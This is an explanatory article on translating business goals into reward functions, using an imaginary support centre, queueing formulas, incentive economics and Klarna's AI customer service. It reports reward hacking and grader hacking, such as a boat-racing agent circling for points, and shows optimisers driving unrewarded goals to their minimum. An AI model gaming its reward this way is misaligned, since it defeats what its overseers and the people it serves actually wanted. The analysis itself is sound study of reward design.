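# Turning business goals into reward functions: how to balance competing objectives

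## What a reward function is and what a business goal leaves unsaid

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer system learns by acting and receiving a number, called the reward, after each action. The reward function is the rule that assigns a reward to each situation and action, and training pushes the system toward behaviour that makes the total reward as large as possible. Engineers use the method to control robots and industrial equipment, and AI companies use it to train language models. A firm that wants such a system to run part of its business has to supply a reward function, but it usually starts with a goal such as "cut costs and keep service good", which somebody must turn into a formula.

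### Reward, policy and return

The standard textbook, Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), lays out the mathematics in its chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. Time runs in steps. At each step the learning system (the "agent") observes its situation (the "state") and picks an action; one step later it receives a reward and finds itself in a new state. A policy is the agent's way of choosing: for every state, the probability of taking each available action. The return is the total reward from some moment onward, and since many tasks have no natural end, later rewards usually count a little less than earlier ones:

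$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

The reward $R_{t+1}$ follows the action at step $t$. The discount factor $\gamma$ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1. At 0, only the next reward counts, and close to 1, distant rewards count almost as much as immediate ones.

Suppose a shop is considering a training course for its staff. The course costs 5 thousand euros in the first month and brings in 2 thousand in the second and 6 thousand in the third. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$, the return in thousands of euros is $-5 + 0.9 \times 2 + 0.81 \times 6 = 1.66$. Doing nothing returns zero, so the best policy is to pay for the course. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the same three rewards come to $-5 + 1 + 1.5 = -2.5$, and the best policy is to skip it. An engineer who picks a low $\gamma$ to make the agent's training run more smoothly is therefore also making an investment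 decision for the shop.

Sutton and Barto's "reward hypothesis" is that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected total of a single signal. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021) disagree in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, arguing that some human preferences do not add up step by step and so cannot be expressed by an additive reward. For example, a client may tolerate one late delivery in a year but cancel the contract at the third. A reward that subtracts the same amount for every late delivery misses this, but the engineer can include a running count of late deliveries in the state and make the penalty depend on it.

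*MLREF* (2026), a paper on designing rewards with the help of language models, says the reward function entirely determines the behaviour a system learns because it is the only task-specific part of the training target, though this is slightly overstated because the training algorithm and the environment also shape the policy. The paper's definition of the design problem allows for these influences, since designers search for the reward function whose trained policy scores best on a separate measure of success. For a business, that measure is the actual goal, and the reward function is only a tool for reaching it.

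### What "cut costs and keep service good" leaves open

A colleague would accept this sentence and start work, but an engineer who has to write it as a function must first decide at least seven things.

- Which costs? Wages and software licences show up in this month's accounts. Refunds and lost customers show up later, perhaps in another department's budget.
- Which quality? A fast answer, a correct answer and a polite answer are different things, and speed often comes at the expense of the other two.
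- Measured how? Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, work through a car journey in which "drive safely" becomes "minimise collisions", which in turn becomes peak acceleration or jerk (how abruptly acceleration changes). A sensor can record those. The stand-in is plausible and also slightly perverse, because the hard braking that avoids a crash raises the peak. Some objectives leave no trace in the data at all, which is why the method in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) includes a structured conversation to find out which ones the system's observations can measure.
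- Over what period? A commuter, as Hayes and colleagues point out, may want to balance time against money on every single trip or only on average over many, and the two call for different methods. A service desk with a good quarterly average can still be dreadful every Monday.
- At what rate of exchange? Few managers have ever stated how many euros of savings justify one more unhappy customer. Any reward function that adds up both contains such a figure, and the name for it here is the implied price: the rate at which the formula trades one objective for another, whether or not anyone chose it. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* has a robot that earns +1 for each empty can it collects and −3 each time its battery dies and someone has to rescue it. One rescue therefore costs three cans, whatever the rescuer thinks of the rate.
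- Within which limits? Labour law, contracts, privacy rules and plain decency all restrict how a firm may cut costs, and the sentence mentions none of them.
- For whom? Operators of a reservoir, in another example from Hayes and colleagues, must serve farmers who want water stored for the irrigation season and people on the shore who want no floods. "Good service" can likewise mean good for the largest accounts, for the average customer or for the worst-served one.

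### Why a manager fills the gaps and an optimiser does not

In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) compare reward functions with employment contracts, using an example from earlier work by Amodei and colleagues. A robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room and is rewarded for each box. When a vase is later placed in its path, the robot knocks it over because the reward doesn't account for vases. A person paid per box, under a contract that also didn't mention vases, would walk around it.

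The written contract is the same, but it is only part of what binds the person. Courts and custom add implied terms. Someone who breaks the vase may have to pay for it, may lose the job or a good reputation, and will probably feel ashamed. Both sides know this when they sign, so neither needs to foresee the vase. The robot has only the formula. If the formula has no term for breakage, a path through the vase that saves one second scores higher than a path around it.

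Adding a penalty for breaking vases fixes only that omission. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that a general penalty for disturbing anything goes too far. The boxes may hold medical equipment that patients need at once, in which case nobody cares about the vase, or the vase may be sacred to those same patients. The right behavior depends on context that no designer can write out in advance. They conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", just as economists treat incomplete contracts as normal.

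The comparison makes people look somewhat better than they are. In 1975 the management scholar Steven Kerr described how organisations reward one thing and hope for another. In the updated version, *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (1995), he writes that most organisms, from rats to humans, find out which activities earn rewards and then do those, or pretend to, often to the near exclusion of everything else. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield take an example from Baker and colleagues, in which mechanics paid per completed repair start misleading customers about which repairs their cars need. Implied terms weaken this tendency in people but don't remove it.

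Kerr called it folly to reward A while hoping for B. Boettger and Greer replied in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B* (1994) that the practice is often sensible, because modern organisations frequently have to serve two contradictory goals. A firm can pay its staff for A and still get a fair amount of B, since professional pride and the opinion of colleagues also motivate them. That defence does not apply to a reward function, because if the formula has no term for B, the system learns B only where it happens to come along with A.

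Leaving one objective unmeasured also changes how strongly a designer should reward the measured one. Holmström and Milgrom, whose result Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply to AI, showed that when one of an agent's tasks is easy to measure and another is not, a strong incentive on the first can draw effort away from the second. For example, a school may do better to pay teachers a fixed salary than to pay them by test scores. For a service desk, this suggests that a precise, heavily rewarded measure of cost per call can do more damage than a vague one.

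### Objectives, proxies, weights and limits

Four terms describe the parts of such a formula. An objective is something the business wants more or less of, such as satisfied customers. A proxy measure is a measurable stand-in for an objective, such as the average score on a customer survey. A weight is the number that sets how much one objective counts relative to another. A constraint is a limit that a plan must stay within, no matter how much reward breaking it would bring.

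A written reward is normally a proxy for what the designer wants. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) assumes that the designer's true reward is too complex to write down exactly, so the agent always optimises an approximation. Reward hacking means scoring well on the written reward without doing what it was meant to encourage. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a system that OpenAI trained on a boat-racing video game, using the game's points as the reward. The system learned to spin in circles around targets that gave points and never finished the race.

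Even with perfect measures, two objectives rarely point to a single best plan. Here are five invented ways for an online shop to ship its orders:

| Plan | Cost per order | Orders arriving next day |
|---|---|---|
| A. Own vans | €6.00 | 96% |
| B. One carrier on contract | €4.00 | 90% |
| C. Ordinary post | €2.50 | 70% |
| D. Several carriers, booked daily | €5.00 | 85% |
| E. Ship nothing | €0.00 | 0% |

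Plan D is a mistake however cost is weighed against speed, because Plan B is both cheaper and faster. The other four plans make up the Pareto front, which *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines as the set of policies that no other policy dominates, meaning that improving one objective worsens another. Plan E is on the front because it costs nothing, and no plan can cost less. It is a degenerate solution, a plan that can score best on the reward as written even though nobody wanted it.

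The usual way to choose among the four is a weighted sum (also called linear scalarisation), which multiplies each objective by its weight and adds the results. If each percentage point of next-day delivery is worth ten cents, B scores best. At five cents, C scores best, and at two cents, the shop should ship nothing. The shop could instead choose by setting a constraint, such as "at least 95 percent next day". Only the vans meet it, and they cost €2 more than B for six extra points, or about 33 cents a point. The manager who set the limit may never have seen this figure, which economists call a shadow price.

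### Three routes into an AI system

People today give business goals to AI systems as coded rewards, as scores for a language model's answers, or as written instructions. Which people, and sometimes which machines, fill in what the goal leaves unsaid depends on the form it takes.

When a reward is written in code, the engineer decides how to balance the objectives. Hayes and colleagues describe the common workflow using the example of a reservoir with a power plant. The engineer sets a large penalty for a flood, a positive reward for the power produced in each time step, and a negative reward for each step in which farmers go short of water. The engineer then trains the agent, looks at what it does, adjusts the numbers and repeats until the behaviour seems acceptable. They call this "semi-blind". Doubling the weight on power need not double the power produced, and a search that stops at the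 first acceptable policy may stop far from the best one. Their evidence includes two studies of a wet clutch, a machine part that should engage quickly and smoothly. The first study used a single reward and got acceptable results. The second tried several ways of combining the two aims and found better policies. They also object that engineers end up making a decision that belongs to someone else, in this case a government.

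Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing language model, replaces the coded reward with a grader. In OpenAI's guide *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, the model produces several answers to each prompt, the grader scores each one, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The guide's example is a model that answers customers' questions about a company's security. It must give a verdict on whether company policy covers the point (yes, no or needs review) and an explanation. One grader checks the verdict against a reference, a second language model scores the explanation from 0 to 1, and the formula is 0.5 × verdict + 0.5 × explanation. A wrong verdict with a perfect explanation therefore scores 0.5, the same as a right verdict with a worthless explanation. A customer wrongly told "yes" might not consider those two answers equally bad. According to OpenAI's *Graders*, such formulas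 can also use multiplication, and verdict × explanation would give every wrong verdict zero.

The grader is itself a proxy, and OpenAI warns of "grader hacking", which shows up when a model's answers score highly with the automatic grader but poorly with human experts. OpenAI's fine-tuning guide also includes a test for any goal. If conscientious experts working separately do not reach the same answers, the task may be too ambiguous to train on. "Good service" fails that test until somebody defines it. OpenAI is now winding down its fine-tuning platform and has closed it to new users. Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning (RFT) with Azure OpenAI o4-mini (Preview)* describes the same method.

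The remaining route is to give a written instruction, with no number, to a language-model agent, which is a language model that acts through tools over many steps. A firm might tell it, for example, to run a vending machine at a profit. This instruction is not a reward function, because no one trains the model on the result. How the agent responds depends largely on the developer's earlier training, which used rewards the firm never saw. The agent has an advantage over the robot with the boxes, because human writing is full of implied terms and a model trained on it will often avoid the vase without being told to. But the firm cannot look up which terms the model has learned or how much weight it gives each one. "Cut costs and keep service good" still needs a rate of exchange between cost and service, and the firm can only infer that rate afterwards from what the agent did.

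## A support centre told to cut costs: why the best-scoring plan is to close

An imaginary telephone support centre receives 100 calls an hour. The average call takes six minutes, and each human agent costs $30 an hour. A software system decides how many agents to put on the phones, and the firm trains it with a reward function meant to express "cut costs and keep service good". Real centres plan their shifts with the formula that follows.

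### Staffing and waiting times

Ten agents are too few to handle a hundred six-minute calls an hour, even though the 600 minutes of work would fill exactly ten agents' time. Calls arrive at random, so agents are sometimes idle, and they can't make up that time when several calls come in together. The queue would keep growing.

The Danish engineer Agner Krarup Erlang worked out formulas for this kind of problem in the early days of the telephone. The formula for queues, Erlang C, gives the probability that a caller has to wait:

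$$P_{\text{wait}} = \frac{\dfrac{a^c}{c!}\cdot\dfrac{c}{c-a}}{\displaystyle\sum_{k=0}^{c-1}\frac{a^k}{k!}+\dfrac{a^c}{c!}\cdot\dfrac{c}{c-a}}$$

Here $c$ is the number of agents and $a$ is the load, the average number of agents busy with calls (in this case 10). Callers who have to wait spend an average of $h/(c-a)$ waiting, where $h$ is the average length of a call. With 14 agents, 17.4 percent of callers wait, for an average of 6/(14 − 10) = 1.5 minutes. Averaged over all callers, that is about 16 seconds.

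| Agents | Wages per hour | Callers who wait | Mean wait, all callers | Wages plus waiting at $1 a minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | $330 | 68% | 246 s | $739 |
| 12 | $360 | 45% | 81 s | $495 |
| 13 | $390 | 29% | 34 s | $447 |
| 14 | $420 | 17% | 16 s | $446 |
| 15 | $450 | 10% | 7 s | $462 |
| 16 | $480 | 6% | 3 s | $486 |

The twelfth agent saves callers 274 minutes of waiting every hour. The fifteenth costs the same $30 and saves 14.

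Erlang C assumes that nobody hangs up. Real callers do, especially in a four-minute queue, so an understaffed centre has shorter waits than the table shows, but it also loses calls, which are missing from the table. This hardly matters with 14 agents, but it matters a great deal once a system is free to choose fewer than 11.

### Rewards that favour closing

Suppose the reward is minus the wage bill. Employing sixteen agents scores −480, employing eleven scores −330, and employing none scores 0, the highest score available. Closing the centre is therefore the best plan under this reward, and a system that still staffs the phones hasn't finished learning.

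The engineer notices that the score leaves out service and subtracts a penalty for the average wait of answered calls, which a phone system can easily report. Closing still scores best, because a closed centre has no wages and the phone log records a wait only when somebody answers. The average wait is then zero divided by zero, which is undefined. An engineer who doesn't want the program to crash may well make it return zero, which gives the closed centre a perfect score for service. In Erlang's model, callers to a closed centre would wait forever, so a penalty on everyone's waiting would rule out closure.

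Requiring at least one answered call barely helps. The system can staff the phones with a single agent, at $30 an hour, and give callers a busy tone whenever that agent is on a call. The nine or so callers who get through don't wait at all, and the other 91 or so aren't counted in the average wait. This plan therefore earns a higher reward than staffing fourteen agents.

### What a lost call has to cost

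The missing term is a charge for each caller who never reaches anyone. The system now has to minimise

$$\text{hourly cost} = 30c + 1 \times (\text{minutes waited}) + p \times (\text{calls lost})$$

where $p$ is the price of a lost call in dollars. If the centre answers everyone, 14 agents are the cheapest choice at $446.12, less than a dollar below 13 agents. If it closes, it loses 100 calls and pays $100p$. Closing therefore beats full service until a lost call costs more than about $4.46. Most of that figure is wages, so the price of waiting has little effect on it: at 50 cents a minute the break-even is $4.19, and at $2 a minute it is $4.72.

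Before the engineer added this term, the implied price of a lost call was zero. Choosing a better price takes some knowledge of the business. If one lost call in twenty drives away a customer worth $200, then $p$ is $10 and the centre should stay open. If most callers are only asking for opening hours that they could find on the website, $p$ may be well under $4.46, and closing the phone line is then a sensible decision.

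The comparison changes if the system can again give callers a busy tone when all agents are on calls. At $4.46 a lost call, eight agents without a queue cost $240 in wages and lose about 34 calls. The total is $391, which is cheaper than either closing or serving everyone. Employing at least one agent is worth the wage unless the price of a lost call falls below about $3.30. So if a firm sets that price just high enough to keep the centre open, the system may turn away a third of its customers. The firm could set a minimum standard instead, but that has its own difficulties.

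### Shorter calls

Now set $p$ at a comfortable $10 and let the system also choose how long calls last, for example by setting a target time for the agents. Erlang's formula gives these costs when the centre answers every call:

| Average call | Cheapest number of agents | Mean wait | Wages plus waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 14 | 16 s | $446 |
| 3 minutes | 8 | 10 s | $257 |
| 1 minute | 3 | 13 s | $112 |
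| 10 seconds | 1 | 4 s | $36 |

In a ten-second call, an agent can greet the caller and hang up. The centre then answers every call, keeps waits short and costs a twelfth of what it did, but no caller gets any help. The formula never included solving problems, but when calls lasted six minutes, agents used the time to solve them anyway.

Angry callers ring back after being hung up on, but not often enough to cancel the saving. Total cost depends on the total time spent on calls, and a six-minute call takes as long as 36 ten-second ones. Each caller would therefore have to ring 36 times before hanging up on people cost as much as helping them.

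### Why the missing objective falls to its minimum

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general version of this. In their model, a person values several attributes of the world that compete for limited resources, and more of each is always better. The person gives a machine a reward that rises with only some of the attributes, and the machine keeps raising that reward as far as it can. If this process converges, every attribute left out of the reward ends at its lowest possible value.

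The proof is by contradiction. If an ignored attribute were still above its minimum when the machine finished optimizing, the machine could lower it a little and spend the freed resources on an attribute that counts toward the reward. That would raise the reward, so the machine could not have finished.

The support centre fits most of these premises. The firm values a low wage bill, short waits, answered calls and solved problems, and would like to improve on each. Its reward covers only the first three. The shared resource is the agents' time. Fourteen agents supply 840 minutes an hour, of which calls take up 600 and the remaining 240 keep the queue short. A minute spent on a difficult problem either makes another caller wait or adds to the wage bill.

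The resource premise is also the most likely to fail. It assumes that solving more problems always uses up something the rewarded attributes need. But callers with unsolved problems ring back, so solving a problem can save time as well as use it. If they rang back often enough, solving problems would raise the reward even without a term for solved problems. The effect is far too weak in this centre, where the system can cut calls to ten seconds, but it could be strong enough where the system can only shorten calls from six minutes to five.

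The result also depends on how far the system optimises its reward. A manager who stops it after the first week may see only improvement. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of an online content recommender whose owner values advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and the community's well-being. The reward includes only revenue and engagement quality. Total value to the owner rises at first, levels off and then falls quickly, and the same happens whichever two of the four the reward includes.

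The two acknowledge that an attribute at its minimum need not be a disaster. Their stronger theorem gives two conditions under which it becomes one. The first is that pushing the world too far in any direction is either impossible or undesirable, as it is, for example, when each extra unit of an attribute is worth less than the one before. The second is that an ignored attribute can fall far enough. When both hold, the person ends up below any given level of well-being.

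The loss at a support centre is limited, because it cannot solve fewer than zero problems. Hanging up after ten seconds saves $410 an hour. If ordinary service would have solved all 100 problems in that hour, the plan is a net loss whenever a solved problem is worth more than $4.10. A system that could also sell customers' data to cover its wage bill could cause much larger losses.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also examine two repairs. One is to forbid the machine to change anything the reward leaves out, so that every gain in reward is a real gain. The support centre would have to keep its share of solved problems constant, so somebody would need to know that this share matters and measure it. They expect this to be hard when the set of attributes is large and unknown, as it is for operators of data-centre cooling.

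The other repair is to change the reward at regular intervals. At each review, the person names the attributes on which an extra unit of resources would currently do the most good. The centre's first reward might focus on waiting times. Once waits are down to 16 seconds, adding another agent does little good, and the next reward should focus on solved problems instead. This works only if the machine changes things slowly relative to how often the reviews happen, and only if it doesn't waste resources. If it might waste them, it could ruin an ignored attribute for a tiny gain elsewhere, and the only safe choice would be to switch it off at once.

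Even if the centre adds solved problems to the reward, the existing terms can still favour leaving problems unsolved. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) studies rewards that give some credit for a step on the way to a goal. In its main example, a system can stay at an intermediate goal and collect a modest reward repeatedly, or move on to the final goal, which gives a large reward once but is followed by a long stretch in an ordinary state. Its average reward is higher if it never moves on. An answered call is likewise only a means to a solved problem. Suppose the centre pays $1 for every answered call and $20 for every solved problem. A customer whose problem is solved may not ring again for six months, while one who rings every working day brings in about $130 over the same period.

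### Workers paid for part of their job

The economic result that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply to AI comes from Holmström and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal—Agent Analyses* (1991), which also shows how large a bonus should be. Suppose that quick calls are measurable and solved problems are not. If the worker doesn't mind risk and does at least some of both tasks, the best bonus for each unit of the measured task is

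$$\alpha = B_1 - B_2 \times \frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}$$

$B_1$ is the value to the employer of another unit of the measured task, and $B_2$ is the same for the unmeasured task. The fraction describes the worker's costs and equals the amount of the unmeasured task that one more unit of the measured task crowds out. If another completed call is worth $5, a solved problem is worth $15, and each extra call displaces a fifth of a solved problem, the best bonus is 5 − 3 = $2. If each extra call displaces two fifths of a solved problem, the best bonus is minus $1, so the firm should pay its agents to complete fewer calls. When doing more of one task makes the other easier, the fraction is negative and the bonus should be higher than $5.

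The article's most extreme case is a building contractor hired by a homeowner. Courtesy and attention to detail are harder to measure than finishing on time, but the job is worthless to the homeowner without some of that care. The contractor divides one supply of effort between care and speed, and any bonus for finishing on time leads the contractor to put none of it into care. The best contract is therefore a fixed fee with no bonus, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk.

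That solution relies on Holmström and Milgrom's assumption that workers like working up to a point, so they will do that much without any incentive and are willing to divide their effort as the employer asks. A fixed wage therefore still gets the homeowner a decent job. But if a system receives the same reward whatever it does, every policy is equally good by that measure, including closing the centre. Their advice to weaken the incentive on the measured task applies to such a system only if something else steers it toward the unmeasured task.

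Their evidence from business fits the theory, but doesn't rule out other explanations. In the fast-food industry of the time, franchise owners kept at least 90 percent of their sales revenue, while managers of very similar company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit bonus on sales or profit. A franchise owner also bears the loss if the restaurant runs down, whereas a manager on a sales bonus would not.

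Two of their other remedies don't depend on human goodwill. An employer can group tasks by how easy they are to measure. The centre could have one team for password resets, with a strong incentive for speed, and another for disputed charges, with no such incentive. Where performance is hard to assess, the employer can also replace an incentive with a prohibition, such as forbidding agents to end a call before the caller agrees.

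### Klarna's customer service

Klarna, a Swedish payments company best known for its "buy now, pay later" loans, launched a customer-service AI assistant built with OpenAI in early 2024. OpenAI reported that the assistant handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two thirds of Klarna's customer-service chats, and did the work of 700 full-time agents. Customers resolved their issues in under 2 minutes, down from 11. Repeat inquiries fell by 25 percent, and satisfaction scores matched those of human agents. OpenAI estimated that the assistant would increase Klarna's profit by $40 million that year.

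These claims come from two companies with something to sell, but they include measures of quality, so Klarna had not simply forgotten about service as the imaginary firm had. A fall in repeat inquiries suggests that the assistant was solving problems and not just ending conversations quickly, although some customers stop writing even when their problems are unsolved.

In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that cost "seems to have been a too predominant evaluation factor" and that the result was lower quality (published in The Star as *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people*, 2025). Klarna planned to make sure that customers could always reach a person. Two people were then working in its new scheme, which lets agents log in from home when they like. In September he told Reuters that the company had "over indexed" and had spent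 six months correcting course (*Europe's AI poster child Klarna taps the brakes on chatbots*, 2025).

Later in May, Siemiatkowski made clear that Klarna was not giving up on AI, according to March (2025) in *Klarna Isn't Backing Down from AI in Customer Service*. That month the company reported that customer service cost $0.19 per transaction, down from $0.32 two years earlier, and that satisfaction had held steady (CX Dive, 2025). Steady satisfaction is hard to reconcile with lower quality, but the average may have hidden a minority of difficult cases. Siemiatkowski has said that customers often called with simple questions, such as whether they had paid, according to CX Dive. An assistant can answer thousands of those well and still fail someone with a disputed debt. He may also have been speaking to investors as much as to customers, since Klarna was preparing to sell shares to the public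 and he told Reuters that investors would look for growth, not savings.

Siemiatkowski said in Observer's *Klarna's First Public Earnings Report* (2025) that by November 2025 the assistant was doing the work of more than 850 full-time staff and had saved $60 million. Yet spending on customer service and operations rose from $44 million in the third quarter of 2024 to $53 million in the third quarter of 2025, according to the accounts in Klarna (2025). The increase doesn't prove that Klarna bought better service, because revenue grew faster, by 26 percent, and the figure covers more than support.

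In 2026 Klarna uses a different number for its main goal, "transaction margin dollars", which its *Second Quarter 2026 Results* (2026) calls "what we optimize for". Klarna (2026) defines them as the revenue left after processing, credit and funding costs. The 2025 accounts calculate this margin before subtracting customer service costs, so cutting support spending doesn't raise it. Bad support lowers it only if customers leave or spend less. But Klarna also reports its operating profit, which rises when support gets cheaper. We can't tell from either number how much service a manager there gives up for a dollar of that profit.

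## The same support centre with two goals: weights, curves and minimum standards

At the imaginary support centre, unlike at Klarna, anyone can work out how much service the firm gives up for each dollar it saves. Assume that the centre must answer all 100 calls an hour and that calls still last six minutes. The system then decides only how many agents to employ, at $30 an hour each, and its two remaining goals are a low wage bill and short waits.

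### What a minute of waiting costs

The twelfth agent saves callers 274 minutes of waiting for $30, or about 11 cents a minute, and is worth hiring if the firm values a minute of a caller's time at more than that. The same division gives a price for every further agent:

| Extra agent | Waiting saved per hour | Price of a minute above which the agent pays |
|---|---|---|
| 12th | 274 min | $0.11 |
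| 13th | 78 min | $0.39 |
| 14th | 31 min | $0.97 |
| 15th | 14 min | $2.16 |
| 16th | 6.5 min | $4.61 |

A reward that charges $1 for each minute waited therefore leads to 14 agents, as does any other price between $0.97 and $2.16. A manager only has to find the right range. The same calculation run backwards shows that a firm with 12 agents acts as if an hour of its customers' time were worth between $7 and $23.

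Weighted sums are common in business. In *Deep Pareto Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Objective Recommender Systems*, Li and Tuzhilin (2024) report that Google and Amazon both use them to choose recommendations. Li and Tuzhilin criticise most such systems for applying the same weights to every customer at every hour. On Alibaba's video platform, people who watch more videos in a session usually spend less time there, but the strength of that link varies widely between viewers and times of day. Their system therefore resets the weights for each viewer and occasion. In a live test against Alibaba's latest production system, it raised the click-through rate by 2 percent, videos watched by 5 percent and viewing time by 7 percent.

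Since all three rose, the old system can't have been on the Pareto front, and Alibaba can't learn from the test how many views a minute of viewing is worth. The new system also predicts viewers' behaviour differently, so flexible weights may account for only part of the gain.

### How a change of units changes the weight

The centre's formula is 30 × agents + 1 × minutes waited. Each of the following changes alters the price of a minute's wait, even though the weight in the code is still 1. If a new phone system reports waits in seconds, a second costs $1 and a minute costs $60, so the staffing system schedules 19 agents. If the accounts department instead records wages in cents, the price of a minute falls to one cent. The staffing system then schedules 11 agents, and callers wait four minutes on average. Replacing the total wait with the average wait per caller has the same effect as recording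 wages in cents, because with 100 callers it also divides the price of a minute by 100.

Engineers often try to avoid this problem by rescaling each goal to run from 0 to 1 and weighting them equally. The price of a minute of waiting then depends on where the scales begin and end. If the system may employ 11 to 16 agents, wages vary by $150 and waiting by 404 minutes, so equal weights set that price at 37 cents and the system employs 12 agents. If it may employ up to 20, which nobody wanted, the price rises to 66 cents and the system employs 13.

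### Minimum standards and the prices they imply

A manager who doesn't want to price a caller's time can set a minimum standard instead, such as "80 percent of calls answered within 20 seconds". Erlang's model gives the share of callers who wait no longer than a time $t$:

$$1 - P_{\text{wait}} \times e^{-(c-a)t/h}$$

As before, $c$ is the number of agents, $a$ the load and $h$ the length of a call. Thirteen agents answer 76 percent of calls within 20 seconds and 14 answer 86 percent, so the standard requires 14. Any price between $0.97 and $2.16 a minute also leads to 14 agents, so the manager has implicitly chosen a price in that range.

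A limit and a weight can lead to the same plan because each only determines where to stop on a list of possible plans. If an engineer knows the list, some price will stop at the same place as the limit. (Some training methods find that price automatically, including one behind a food-delivery company's service agent.) But the list changes with call volume and wages. The table compares the 80 percent standard with a fixed price of $1.50 a minute:

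| Conditions | Agents under the standard | Price per minute it implies | Agents at $1.50 a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night, 10 calls an hour | 3 | $1.74 to $12.94 | 2 |
| Ordinary hour, 100 calls | 14 | $0.97 to $2.16 | 14 |
| Rush hour, 200 calls | 25 | $0.76 to $1.40 | 26 |
| Ordinary hour, wages of $50 | 14 | $1.62 to $3.60 | 13 |

The third agent at night saves only 17 minutes of waiting because so few people call. Under the price, the firm spends that money on the rush hour instead, where it saves more waiting. Under the standard, the firm promises people who call at 3 a.m. the same service as everyone else. When wages rise to $50, the firm pays the whole increase under the standard, while under the price callers bear part of it by waiting longer. The price suits a firm that wants the most service for its money, but a firm that has promised its customers a certain level of service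 is better off with the standard.

A standard can also imply a price so high that few managers would agree to it if they saw it. If the manager sets the standard at 99 percent instead of 80 percent, the centre needs 19 agents at ordinary volume and wages. The nineteenth is worth hiring only if a minute of waiting costs at least $45, or about $2,700 an hour.

### Plans that no weights can select

Each number of agents from 11 to 16 is the best choice at some price, because every extra agent saves less waiting than the one before. Some other choices don't have these diminishing returns. Suppose the centre has three plans, each scored out of ten for speed and for problems solved. Plan A scores (10, 0), Plan B scores (0, 10) and Plan C scores (4, 4).

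No weights make Plan C the best. If the two weights add up to 1, Plan C always scores 4, while the better of A and B always scores at least 5. Yet C is on the Pareto front, since neither of the others beats it on both goals. It lies in a part of the front that Vamplew, Smith and colleagues call a concave region in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), and a weighted sum cannot select plans there. Multiplying each plan's two scores gives C 16 points and the others zero, while taking the lower score gives C 4 points and the others zero.

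If the firm uses Plan A one day and Plan B the next, it averages (5, 5), which beats Plan C on both goals. A firm that cares only about monthly averages should therefore alternate, and it should use a weighted sum, which rules out Plan C, rather than multiply the scores. Its customers may disagree, because on any given day they get either quick answers that don't help or help that arrives very late.

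The difference is when the firm multiplies. If it averages the scores first, alternation scores 5 × 5 = 25 and beats Plan C's 16. If it multiplies each day's scores first and then averages the results, alternation scores zero. The general word for the final score is *utility*. Researchers call the utility of the average scores "scalarised expected returns" and the average of the daily utilities "expected scalarised returns". *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) gives a similar example, in which one policy's averages are 50% higher than another's on both objectives but its utility is zero every time.

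Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026) explain in *It's a matter of timescale* that, with a weighted sum, it makes no difference whether the firm scores each result before averaging or averages first. With a curve, the order matters, even at the support centre. Suppose the firm sets the cost of a wait in dollars at the square of its length in minutes, so that half a minute costs 25 cents, one minute $1 and two minutes $4. If it squares each caller's wait and adds up the results, the best number of agents is 15. If it squares the average wait and multiplies by 100 callers, the best number is 13, because the average hides the few long waits.

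A minimum standard has the same ambiguity. If every hour must reach 80 percent, the centre needs 14 agents throughout. If only the monthly average must reach it, the centre can schedule 14 agents in 41 percent of hours and 13 in the rest, which saves about $18 an hour.

Mertens and colleagues point out that a company may care about both kinds of result. Average waits affect its costs, but a few customers who wait very long can damage its reputation with bad reviews. But training for individual results is harder. Hayes and colleagues note that many reinforcement learning methods rely on splitting the return into the immediate reward and everything after it, and a curve applied to the total doesn't split that way.

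### Diminishing returns, thresholds and strict priorities

The squared charge gives diminishing returns. Cutting a wait from three minutes to two saves $5, while cutting it from one minute to nothing saves $1. At a flat price per minute, the order in which a system answers callers doesn't matter, since any time that one caller gains, another loses. With the squared charge, answering whoever has waited longest saves the most.

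A threshold can have the opposite effect. Under the 80 percent standard, a caller who has waited 21 seconds counts as a failure, and another ten minutes won't make the figure worse. If the system can choose the order, it scores best by answering callers who have waited less than 20 seconds and leaving the others until nobody else is waiting.

Mertens and colleagues saw something similar when they trained systems to schedule three workers who handle toxic substances. The workers had different levels of skill, and each did one of three tasks a day for 30 days. Each worker's monthly score dropped around a total dose of 400 and levelled off above it, and the system maximised the sum of the three scores. When training averaged the scores of individual months, the system rotated the workers and kept all of them near 400. When training scored the average month, the system protected the two more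 skilled workers and largely sacrificed the third. Because scores level off, a further dose to a worker already far above 400 reduces the sum only a little.

Mertens and colleagues also multiplied these two scores by a daily one, and the least skilled worker fared even worse. They think this suggests that the employer needs more staff or better protection. The experiment is only an illustration, with one invented problem and three training runs per method. They also used a different training algorithm for each criterion, which may explain part of the difference.

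Another way to avoid weights is to put the goals in strict order, called a lexicographic ordering. The system does as well as it can on the most important goal and uses the next one only to break ties. Ties almost never happen, so the later goals rarely matter. If "customers come first" is read this way, a centre with 20 desks fills all 20, because every extra agent shortens waits a little, although the last one saves callers a total of 18 seconds an hour. If keeping wages low comes first, the centre employs 11 agents, or none if it may close.

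Ranking the goals works better if the most important one has a set target. For example, "Answer 80 percent of calls within 20 seconds, then keep wages low" leads to 14 agents. Vamplew and colleagues note that no single number can represent a strict order in general. But with a limited list of plans, a large enough weight can produce the same choice as a strict order. At the centre with 20 desks, any price above about $100 a minute leads to staffing every desk.

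### Fulfillment Priority Logic

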